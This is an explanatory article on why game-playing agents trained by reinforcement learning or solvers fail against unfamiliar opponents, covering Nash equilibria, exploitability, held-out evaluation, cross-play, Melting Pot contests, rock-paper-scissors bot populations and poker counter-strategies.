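# Why game-playing agents fail against new opponents, and how to train and test them for opponents they have not met

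## Games, strategies and what an equilibrium promises

Programs that play games against other players, from poker to real-time strategy, mostly get their skill in one of two ways. Some use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error over a very large number of games. Others use an algorithm, usually called a solver, to compute their play from the rules. Both methods produce a policy (or strategy), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can observe. Builders tend to judge a policy by its results against the opponents they have at hand. Those results can mislead badly, because an agent that beats everything it trained against can still lose to a weaker opponent it has not met.

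In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) took seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em and built a counter-strategy to each, a policy designed to beat that one opponent. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who folds every hand loses 750. One of the seven programs, A60, was a failed experiment, so weak that its own counter-strategy won 2,170 per hand against it. Yet the other six counter-strategies all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557. The one built against PsOpti4, a far sounder program, beat PsOpti4 by 137 and lost to A60 by 227. Another program, CFR5, was an approximate equilibrium, not designed to beat any particular opponent. It lost to none of the seven, but it won only 93 per hand against A60. Game theory explains both why the counter-strategies lost to A60 and why CFR5 was safe but won little.

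### Games, hidden information and policies

A game consists of players, the policies available to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of policies. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, such as the card game Hanabi, all players receive the same payoff. General-sum games include both of these kinds and the many games in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as with two drivers at a crossroads or a buyer and a seller.

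Games also differ in what the players can see. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with three versions of chess. In the ordinary game, both players see the whole board. In a variant, some squares hide the opponent's pieces. In another, both players move at the same time, which also counts as hidden information because neither knows the other's choice when making their own. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as poker positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. A policy must give the same action probabilities at every position in an information set.

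In games with hidden information, playing well often requires choosing moves at random. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a mixed policy randomises. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 1 × ½ + 0 × ¼ − 1 × ¼ = ¼ per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses ¼, so the best response is to play paper every time. Schmid shows that there is always a pure best response. An agent that trains until it has a best response to one opponent therefore has no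 reason to randomise, even though any pure policy in this game loses every round to an opponent who knows it.

### Equilibrium, value and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own policy. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third.

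Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected payoff to the first player when the first player uses policy $\pi$ and the second uses $\sigma$. In a zero-sum game the second player receives $-u(\pi,\sigma)$. A cautious first player could look for the policy whose worst case is least bad. The payoff which that policy secures is the value of the game:

$$v = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

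The second equality is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It means that the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest the second player can hold them to. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, but many games favour one player and so have a value above or below zero.

Exploitability is how far below the value a policy falls against its worst-case opponent:

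$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The rock-heavy policy above has an exploitability of ¼, "always rock" has an exploitability of 1, and the uniform policy has none. Where an agent has to play both seats, researchers usually average over the two. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use this version, in which the agent plays $\pi$ in the first seat and $\sigma$ in the second:

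$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'} u(\pi,\sigma')}{2}$$

The value of the game cancels out, so nobody needs to know it in order to compute the figure.

### Why an equilibrium policy holds against strangers

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the game's value, on average, against any opponent whatever. The proof takes a few lines. Let $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ be an equilibrium. The second player cannot gain by leaving $\sigma^*$, and the second player's gain is the first player's loss, so for every $\sigma$

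$$u(\pi^*,\sigma) \ge u(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$$

It remains to show that the right-hand side is the value. The first player cannot gain by leaving $\pi^*$ either, so for every $\pi$

$$\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) \le u(\pi,\sigma^*) \le u(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$$

So no policy has a better worst case than $u(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$, and by the first inequality this is the worst case of $\pi^*$. Hence $u(\pi^*,\sigma^*) = v$, and $u(\pi^*,\sigma) \ge v$ for every $\sigma$.

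The argument makes no assumption about $\sigma$, so it holds whether the opponent is familiar or new, weak or strong, and even if the opponent has a complete copy of $\pi^*$. An agent that plays an equilibrium policy in each seat, and takes the two seats equally often, cannot lose on average. It does not matter which equilibrium the agent has found. Johanson and colleagues note that if a game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and a first player's policy from one forms an equilibrium with a second player's policy from another.

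The guarantee covers only expected payoff, and luck can outweigh a player's advantage for a long time. In limit hold'em, a player who is better by 0.01 small bets per hand needs more than a million hands to be 95 per cent certain of finishing ahead. The guarantee is also weaker in large games, where the computed policy is only an approximate equilibrium. If a policy has exploitability $\varepsilon$, its expected payoff can fall as much as $\varepsilon$ below the game's value, but no further.

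### Where the guarantee stops

The equilibrium policy may not win much. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would earn 1 every round. An opponent earns less than the value of the game only by taking actions that do badly against the equilibrium policy itself, and rock-paper-scissors has no such actions. Poker has them, so CFR5 won against A60, but the 93 per hand it won was only about 4 per cent of what the purpose-built counter-strategy won.

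Sequential games add another cause. Schmid points out that a policy can secure the value of the whole game while playing badly in some of the positions that might arise. For example, a chess policy that guarantees a draw from the start may squander its advantage after the opponent blunders away a queen. It still keeps its guarantee as long as it gets at least a draw.

How much this matters depends on the opponents. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Securing Equal Share* that people stray so far from equilibrium in large games that equilibrium agents often beat them anyway. Rudolph and colleagues report that in complex games, agents with low but nonzero exploitability also tend to win reliably. High exploitability is harder to interpret. Schmid compares a strong chess program that has one obscure losing line with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, even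 though the first is clearly the better player.

The guarantee does not hold at all outside two-player zero-sum games. In Schmid's example, two drivers meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and if both go they crash. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

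"Row goes, column stops" is an equilibrium, and so is "row stops, column goes". In a third, each driver goes with probability 1/101. If the row driver has learnt the first equilibrium and the column driver the second, both go and both lose 100, even though each plays a policy that belongs to an equilibrium. The proof fails at its first step because the crash hurts both drivers, whereas in a zero-sum game a departure that hurts the column player must benefit the row player.

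The problem remains even when players' interests are fully shared. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Left–left and right–right are both equilibria with perfect scores, but when a left-side driver meets a right-side driver, both score 0. They fail for lack of a common convention rather than lack of skill, since each policy scores perfectly with its own partner.

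With more than two players, the guarantee no longer holds, even when the payoffs sum to zero. In a three-player vote that Ge and colleagues analyse, each player picks 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0; otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the other player loses 1. "All pick 0" and "all pick 1" are both equilibria, but an agent playing the first loses 1 every round against two players playing the second. If the agent instead picks 0 with probability $p$, it loses $p$ on average against two players who always pick 1, and $1-p$ against two who always pick 0. The best it can guarantee is therefore an average loss of ½, which is worse than its fair share of 0.

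Ge and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent can secure an equal share in such games only if it models its opponents and they all use the same policy and adapt only to a limited degree. Strong programs still exist for six-player poker, Mahjong and Diplomacy. Their designers had little theory to guide them and demonstrated the programs' strength through results against actual players.

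### How programs arrive at a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, observes what happens and collects rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In policy gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, the agent plays many episodes and then shifts its policy slightly towards the actions that led to more reward than expected. In a game, the only reward may be a single number at the end for a win or a loss. The agent does not need to know the rules because it learns from experience.

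This framework has no separate place for an opponent, and if the opponent's policy is fixed it needs none. Suppose that in state $s$ the agent takes action $a$ while the opponent takes action $b$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid s)$. From the agent's side, the chance of moving to state $s'$ is

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

When the opponent plays a fixed policy $\sigma$, the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards. With hidden information, the agent must also infer from the opponent's earlier play what the opponent is likely to hold, but the fixed policy determines those probabilities too. The agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem whose solution is a best response to $\sigma$. The same reduction works for a fixed distribution over several opponents.

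This convenience has a drawback that largely answers the opening question, which is that the agent's objective ignores every opponent outside the training set. An agent that trains against "always rock" learns to play paper and wins every round. It then loses every round to "always scissors", a policy exactly as weak as the one it trained on. Even ranking policies as weaker or stronger is unreliable here, because three policies can beat one another in a circle. The poker counter-strategies showed the same pattern on a larger scale, beating the opponents they were trained against and losing to others.

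Self-play removes the need to choose an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself; here the term also covers agents that learn alongside one another. The opponent improves as the learner does, but the learning problem keeps changing. If each new policy in rock-paper-scissors is a best response to the last, the policies cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

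Even so, self-play has produced very strong agents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained one for a strategy game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Developers also use self-play in games that are not two-sided contests, even though the equilibrium guarantee does not extend to them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) applies one combination of self-play and search to cooperative Hanabi and the team card game dou dizhu, as well as to the board game Stratego.

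Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard solver for games with hidden information, is designed to find an equilibrium directly. It tracks each action's regret, which is what the action would have earned over all rounds so far minus what the player did earn. A rule called regret matching then plays each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. For example, if a player opens with rock against paper, the payoff is −1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2, and the next policy is to play paper with probability ⅓ and scissors with probability ⅔.

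In a game with many decisions, CFR keeps a separate tally of regret at every information set. It weights the payoffs there by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that point if the player were trying to reach it, hence the name "counterfactual". The sum of these local regrets bounds the regret for the whole game. If two players using CFR have total regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$ after $T$ rounds, their average policies form an equilibrium to within $(R_1+R_2)/T$. This error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a refinement, CFR+, gets closer to $1/T$ in practice. In 2015, researchers used CFR+ to solve limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The convergence result applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, and the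 latest policy may still be highly exploitable.

### New opponents, new partners and new games

Complaints that trained agents "do not generalise" conflate failures against new opponents, with new partners and in new games. A new opponent plays the same game, with interests opposed to the agent's and an unfamiliar policy. If the game has two players and is zero-sum, some policy secures at least the game's value on average against any opponent, and the agent's losses below that value measure how far training has missed such a policy. A new partner also plays the same game, but shares the agent's interests. As in the example of the two sides of the road, an agent can be perfect with its training partner and useless with the next one. Researchers call cooperating with a new partner, without practising together first, zero-shot coordination. A new game changes the rules, the payoffs or the map,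 so an equilibrium policy for the old game carries no guarantee and may not even specify an action for the situations that arise.

Researchers have used similar language to describe agents that fail against new opponents and agents that fail when the game changes. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents which treat the other players as part of the environment can overfit to the policies those players used in training. Their remedy, policy-space response oracles, trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, wrote that existing systems need retraining whenever the game itself changes, for instance if the knight in chess starts to move in a straight line. They turned to language models for the flexibility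 to handle such changes. A solver's policy that no opponent could beat at ordinary chess could still fail under the changed rules.

Experiments have to separate these changes for their results to be interpretable. The evaluation suite *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the environment and varies the other players, so that a drop in score reflects the unfamiliar players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) instead addresses both changes, with a training method for two-player games that varies the environment and the other player together.

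In training, however, the two kinds of variety can affect each other. Agents in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained only in self-play but across many environments, and then cooperated better with unfamiliar partners, including people. In the opposite direction, *MARSHAL* (2025) found that language models trained against a fixed expert opponent did markedly worse on different games than models trained in self-play.

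## Measuring performance against opponents kept out of training

An agent's results against its training opponents show little beyond how well it fitted them. To find out how it will do against others, the developer has to keep some opponents out of training and test the agent against them. The developer should set these opponents aside before training starts, because each later look at them is a chance to tune the agent to them. A sensible plan has a training pool, a validation group for choosing between versions of the agent, and a held-out group that only the finished agent plays. Near-copies of a policy should go into the same group. If an agent trains against one saved version of a program and is tested against a slightly later one, it has in effect already played its test opponent. The developer should also decide in advance the number of games, how they are split between seats, and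 the passing score.

### The generalisation gap

Setting a pass mark is difficult because opponents differ in strength. Suppose an agent wins 70 per cent of its games against its training opponents and 50 per cent against held-out ones. It may have overfitted, or the held-out opponents may simply be better players. The generalisation gap is the loss that remains after allowing for strength. Let $\bar u_T$ and $\bar u_H$ be the agent's average results against the training and held-out groups, and let $\bar b_T$ and $\bar b_H$ be the results of some yardstick player against the same groups. Then

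$$\text{gap} = (\bar u_T - \bar b_T) - (\bar u_H - \bar b_H)$$

The agent in this example wins 70 per cent of its games against the training group and 50 per cent against the held-out group. If the yardstick wins 60 per cent and 42 per cent, the agent's lead over it shrinks from 10 points to 8. The gap is then 2 points, and stronger opponents account for nearly all of the agent's drop. If the yardstick wins 60 per cent against both groups, the agent goes from 10 points ahead of it to 10 points behind. The gap is then 20 points, and the whole drop is the agent's own failure.

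A near-equilibrium policy can serve as the baseline. In the poker experiments of Johanson and colleagues, the counter-strategy to PsOpti4 lost to A60, but the approximate equilibrium CFR5 beat A60, so A60's strength cannot explain the loss. But in large games a near-equilibrium policy may take too much computation to find, and outside two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy has no performance guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium policy is uninformative as a baseline because it averages zero against weak and strong opponents alike.

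The alternative is an agent trained directly against the held-out opponent. Such an agent approximates the best response, so its score estimates the highest score possible against that opponent. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained such agents, which they call exploiters, for the test situations in their suite of multi-player games. In one game, nine players claim territory by painting it. Agents trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 236.3 when playing one another. When one of them joined eight aggressive players it had not trained with, it scored 27.3. An agent that moved at random scored 1.8 in the same position, and an exploiter scored 273.4, which shows that a much higher score was possible.

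Exploiters can fail too. In King of the Hill, two teams of four fight for the centre of a map. Against one held-out team, the exploiter scored −990.4, the same as random play, while agents trained by self-play with another method, V-MPO, scored −3.2. Leibo and colleagues explain that the held-out team was too strong for a beginner to learn from, whereas in self-play all the opponents start weak and improve together. An exploiter's score is therefore only a lower bound on what is possible, so it is safer to use the best score that any available agent achieves.

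Even a successful exploiter is a harsh standard for an agent meeting an opponent for the first time. The exploiter knows its opponent from the first move, while the agent has to find out whom it is playing. Some of the agent's shortfall comes from not knowing this at the start, and no training could remove that part.

Unfamiliar partners can also make an agent look better than it is. In a cooking game from the same suite, A3C agents scored 0.0 with their training partners and 252.2 with unfamiliar ones. The random agent scored 247.8 with the same unfamiliar partners, so those partners must have been doing nearly all the cooking. A test therefore needs both a weak baseline, such as a random or idle player, and a strong one.

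### Cross-play between separate training runs

A developer without outside opponents can make some by repeating the training. In cross-play, agents from separate runs play each other, and the results form a matrix. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues used such matrices to define joint-policy correlation, a measure of how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. The following procedure applies to a two-player game with no negative rewards.

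1. Run the same training several times, changing only the random seed. Run $i$ produces a first-seat policy $\pi_1^i$ and a second-seat policy $\pi_2^i$.
2. Play every first-seat policy with every second-seat policy. Enter the average total reward of the two players for $\pi_1^i$ and $\pi_2^j$ in row $i$, column $j$. Lanctot and colleagues averaged over 100 episodes.
3. Take the mean of the diagonal, $\bar D$, where the two policies trained together, and the mean of all the other entries, $\bar O$, where they did not.
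4. Compute the proportional loss, $R = (\bar D - \bar O)/\bar D$.

Five runs, for example, give 25 pairings, of which 5 lie on the diagonal and 20 off it.

This design controls for differences in strength. Each policy appears once on the diagonal and is paired equally often with every other partner off the diagonal. A generally strong policy therefore raises the diagonal and off-diagonal means by the same amount, and the difference between them reflects only how well particular pairs work together.

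Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to independent learners, agents that treat each other as part of the environment. In their laser-tag game, two players move around a grid and see only part of it. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam earns one point and sends the victim back to a starting position. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points per episode between them, and pairs from different runs earned 20.03. The loss is

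$$R = \frac{30.44 - 20.03}{30.44} = 0.342$$

or 34.2 per cent, although the training procedures were identical except for the random seed.

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

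The published figure for small3 is 62.5 per cent, but the printed averages give 60.7 per cent. The loss is greater on larger maps, where each player sees a smaller share of the map. Training against a pool of policies reduces the loss sharply, to 5.5 per cent on the smallest map.

The other two games, gathering and pathfind, show almost no loss. In gathering, the players collect apples and cannot tag each other. In pathfind, both score when both reach their destinations, but each can simply walk to its own. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games require no coordination, so a change of partner hardly matters. In *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) offer a way to check this in advance. Their "level of influence" is the mutual information between an agent's reward and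 its partner's policy, given the agent's own policy. It measures how much knowing the partner would improve a prediction of the agent's reward. They estimate it by pairing agents with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of separate self-play runs. Varied training partners help more where the value is higher. Where it is zero, the choice of partner has no effect on the reward, so a test with new partners from the same group would show no difference.

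A low loss in cross-play does not prove that agents will do well against new opponents. Agents that score equally badly with everyone show no loss, so $\bar O$ matters as well as the ratio. All the runs also use the same training method, so their agents may have the same weaknesses. The measure does not work for two-player zero-sum games, because the two rewards in every cell add up to zero, and whatever one seat loses with strangers the other seat gains. It does work for laser tag, because a tagged player loses no points. Purely competitive games need test opponents from another source.

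### Melting Pot and its contests

Melting Pot provides such opponents. Leibo and colleagues began with 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded these to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Each scenario combines a game with a "background population" of players that the tested agents have never met. Developers may train agents in the game itself as much as they like. The score is the average reward of the tested agents only.

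The scenarios vary in how many strangers there are. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and this tests whether a few newcomers disrupt them. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the others' habits. To build a background population, the designers choose a behaviour, reward bots for it in training and check the results over 10 to 30 episodes. For a game that requires trust, they wanted reliable partners but could not train agents to understand trust, so they penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of a shared room. Each bot then harvested only its own half, as a trustworthy partner would.

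The results include clear cases of overfitting. In a stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, while a hare is a smaller but safe prize. Leibo and colleagues used a method called OPRE to train some agents for their own reward and others for the group's. Among themselves, the group-minded agents scored 41.6 and the self-interested agents 29.5, so training scores alone would have favoured the group-minded agents. But as visitors among players who mostly hunted hares, the group-minded agents scored 2.4, barely above the random agent's 1.3, while the self-interested agents scored 26.4. The group-minded agents had learnt a way of cooperating that worked only when others cooperated too.

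A benchmark with held-out opponents measures performance against unfamiliar agents only if researchers run the held-out tests. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate, trains and evaluates on four Melting Pot games without the test scenarios, so its Melting Pot scores do not measure performance with unfamiliar agents. The study states this, but a reader comparing scores across papers could easily miss it.

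A test is harder to keep sound when teams compete to score well on it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest on four of the games. Teams first developed their agents on 22 open scenarios. They then had ten days to submit agents to 12 held-out scenarios and adjust them in response to the scores. The final ranking used 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission. Eight of 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline, but the winner had written separate rules by hand for each game. The top two teams excelled in a few games and did badly in others. Some agents did well at the expense of the background players. In one recorded episode, two agents eliminated the only background player and shared the territory.

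The organisers concluded that entrants had overfitted despite the held-out scenarios, and they suspect that the final scenarios resembled the open ones too closely. The contest rules may also have contributed. The 12 practice scenarios were among the 51 that decided the ranking, so teams had received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results and found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not call for cooperation, the ability the contest was meant to measure.

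The successor contest switched to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents negotiated, haggled and organised strikes in text. Every team used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it. On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational agent" baseline. These scores do not indicate what current models can do. Several entrants reported markedly higher scores during development, which the organisers think may again reflect overfitting. If so, fixing the model does not prevent overfitting, since the code around it can also fit the development scenarios.

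### The rock-paper-scissors tournament bots

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests purely competitive play against a population of 43 bots from two programming tournaments in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and both players can use the full history. Some bots are deliberately weak, such as one that always throws rock. Others search the history for patterns, predict the next throw and allow for an opponent who is doing the same. Throwing uniformly at random guarantees an average score of zero, so an agent can only score steadily above zero by working out what its opponent is doing.

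Each player receives two scores. The first is its average winnings per match over the whole population. The second is its loss to the bot that beats it most heavily, a rough stand-in for exploitability. The combined score is the first minus the second.

| Player | Average winnings | Worst loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (tournament bot) | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder (tournament bot) | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
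| PopRL (trained on the bots and a copy of itself) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model, no training on the game) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

No learning method had a higher combined score than the two leading bots. PopRL came closest, but it had trained on all 43 bots, so its result is a training score. The 9.31 for uniform play is also misleading, because no opponent can beat uniform play on average. That number is the worst of 43 noisy averages, one of which will always look like a loss.

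Lanctot and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent, IMPALA, on 33 of the 43 bots and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. IMPALA won about 220 points per match against bots it had trained on, and still won 120 to 130 against held-out bots. Repeating the splits largely evens out differences in bot strength, because both strong and weak bots appear in the tests. That leaves a generalisation gap of 90 to 100 points, or a little over 40 per cent, part of which may come from training on 33 bots instead of all 43.

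In a further experiment, the researchers trained a neural network to predict throws in matches between 30 of the bots. Its accuracy fell mainly when the bot it was predicting was new. It predicted familiar bots correctly 69.1 per cent of the time when they played other familiar bots, and 67.4 per cent when they played new ones. For new bots, the figures were 57.8 and 55.7 per cent. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The network had learnt patterns that many bots share, along with habits peculiar to those it had studied.

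### How many opponents a test needs

Many tests use only about ten held-out bots, which is a small number. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) pairs every method with the same 12 partners in one cooking game. Using the same partners makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well the results would hold for other partners.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number. Suppose a developer draws $n$ opponents independently from some population and records a result between 0 and 1 against each. The probability that the average differs from the true population average by $t$ or more is at most

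$$2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 95 per cent confidence this must be no more than 0.05, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}$$

With $t = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.689/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 opponents are enough to estimate the average win rate to within 10 percentage points. A margin of 5 points requires 738 opponents. With only 12 opponents, the margin is 39 points.

The bound allows for the worst case in how results vary, so it often requires more opponents than necessary. If the agent's win rates against different opponents had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 16 opponents would give a 10-point margin by the usual normal approximation. But the developer would have to know that standard deviation beforehand, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of it.

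Playing more games against the same opponents does not solve the problem. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the agent's true win rate from one opponent to the next, and $s^2$ the average variance of a single game against a given opponent. With $n$ opponents and $m$ games against each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{nm}$$

Extra games shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 30 points, the standard error with five opponents is still 13 points after a million games against each. By contrast, the Hoeffding bound holds with a single game against each of 185 opponents.

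These opponents also have to be independent draws from the population that the agent will face, which is usually the weakest part of a test. Ten versions saved from one training run are closer to one independent opponent than to ten. The 43 tournament bots are not fully independent either, because Greenberg is an extension of Iocaine Powder. Melting Pot uses scenarios that its designers chose deliberately, and no formula can turn them into a random sample.

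A sample that gives an accurate average can also miss a rare but disastrous opponent. If one opponent in a hundred beats the agent every time, a sample of 185 has a 16 per cent chance (0.99¹⁸⁵) of including none of them. A developer needs a sample of 299 to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one. If the agent will face deliberate attack, training an adversary against it is a better use of effort than drawing more opponents at random.

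### Why one rating is not enough

Developers often condense results like these into a rating. Elo, the best-known system, gives each player a number $r$ and predicts that player A's expected score against player B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}$$

Elo's formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be the favourite against C. Rock, paper and scissors break this rule. In a tournament with one copy of each, all three receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match in every pairing, although the same side always wins.

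Ratings also depend on who else takes part. In a round robin with one rock player, one paper player and eight scissors players, where a draw counts as half a win, rock beats every scissors player and scores 8 out of 9. Each scissors player scores 4.5, and paper, which beats only rock, scores 1. Elo therefore makes rock the strong favourite against paper, even though paper always wins that match. A developer could raise an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats to the tournament.

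Tešić and colleagues trace the weakness to averaging, which Elo shares with the related systems TrueSkill and Glicko. One alternative, Nash averaging, treats the choice of player as a game and rates everyone against an equilibrium mixture of the players, so adding copies of a player does not change the ratings. In the example it rates rock, paper and scissors equally, which is fairer but still does not show who beats whom. The choice of system does not always matter. Smith and colleagues ranked their contest entries by Elo and three other methods, and the same three agents ranked highest under all four.

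A full table of results shows how an agent does against each opponent, which a single rating leaves out. Greenberg has the highest average of the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots, but 37 of the others do at least as well as Greenberg against at least one opponent. The table also shows which opponent beats an agent most heavily, although an opponent outside the table may beat it by more. The bots' worst losses within the population averaged 316.1 per match. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new agents specifically to beat each bot, the average loss rose to 420.3.

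## Training against fixed opponents

After setting up a test, the developer has to choose whom the agent trains against. The simplest choice is one opponent whose policy never changes, such as a computer player that comes with the game. Progress is then easy to measure, but the agent learns a best response to that opponent alone.

### What a fixed opponent leaves untested

Let $z$ be a complete game, from the first move to the last, and $r(z)$ the agent's payoff at the end of it. The probability of $z$ is a product of three factors: $\pi(z)$, the probability that the agent makes its own moves in $z$, $\sigma(z)$, the same for the opponent, and $c(z)$, the same for chance events such as the deal. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

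$$u(\pi,\sigma) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma(z)\,c(z)\,r(z)$$

If $z$ contains a move that the opponent never makes, then $\sigma(z) = 0$ and the game adds nothing to the sum, whatever the agent would have done in it. Suppose a poker opponent never raises in the last betting round. The agent could fold its best hands to every raise in that round without changing its training score. A new opponent who does raise there would win many pots from it.

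A neural network still produces some action in these situations by extrapolating from those it encountered in training. The action is sometimes sensible, but training does not correct it when it isn't. The factor $\pi(z)$ narrows the agent's experience further, because as the agent settles on a winning line of play, it stops trying others and encounters less and less of the game.

Training against a fixed opponent also tends to produce a predictable policy, because a best response does not need to randomise. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) trained attackers and defenders of a simulated computer network, each against a fixed opponent. The resulting attack policies were deterministic, and the defence policies were mostly deterministic.

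The payoff is also the same whether an agent exploits a mistake that many players make or a quirk of one program. SMAC, a widely used benchmark, has teams of learning agents fight computer-controlled units in the strategy game StarCraft II. *SMAClite* (2023) found that changing the units' difficulty level in three SMAC scenarios made no difference to the rewards of randomly acting agents, to at least ten decimal places. The units seem to follow a single scripted order to advance on a fixed point and attack. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier finding that agents that could see only their own identity number and the time did about as well on SMAC as agents with all the available information. An agent can do well against such a predictable opponent by memorising a sequence of moves.

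### Counter-strategies in poker

Such specialisation can badly weaken an agent against other opponents. Johanson and colleagues built counter-strategies for poker, and all but one lost to the weak program A60. Limit hold'em has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, too many for them to compute an exact best response, so they used an abstraction, a smaller game that treats some hands as identical. The abstraction has about 6.45 × 10⁹ states. Their method, frequentist best response, has four steps.

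1. Record the target program playing the full game, usually for 5 million hands. One million can be enough for a reasonable result.
2. Match each of the target's decisions to an information set in the abstraction, and count how often it folded, called or raised there.
3. Turn the counts into a model of the target. If it raised in 30 of 100 observations, the model raises with probability 0.3. Where there are no observations, the model always calls.
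4. Compute the best response to this model within the abstraction, and use it to play the full game.

The target's opponent in the first step determines which situations the researchers observe. They got better coverage by recording the target against a trivial player that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. Recording the target against itself or a near-equilibrium program took considerably more hands.

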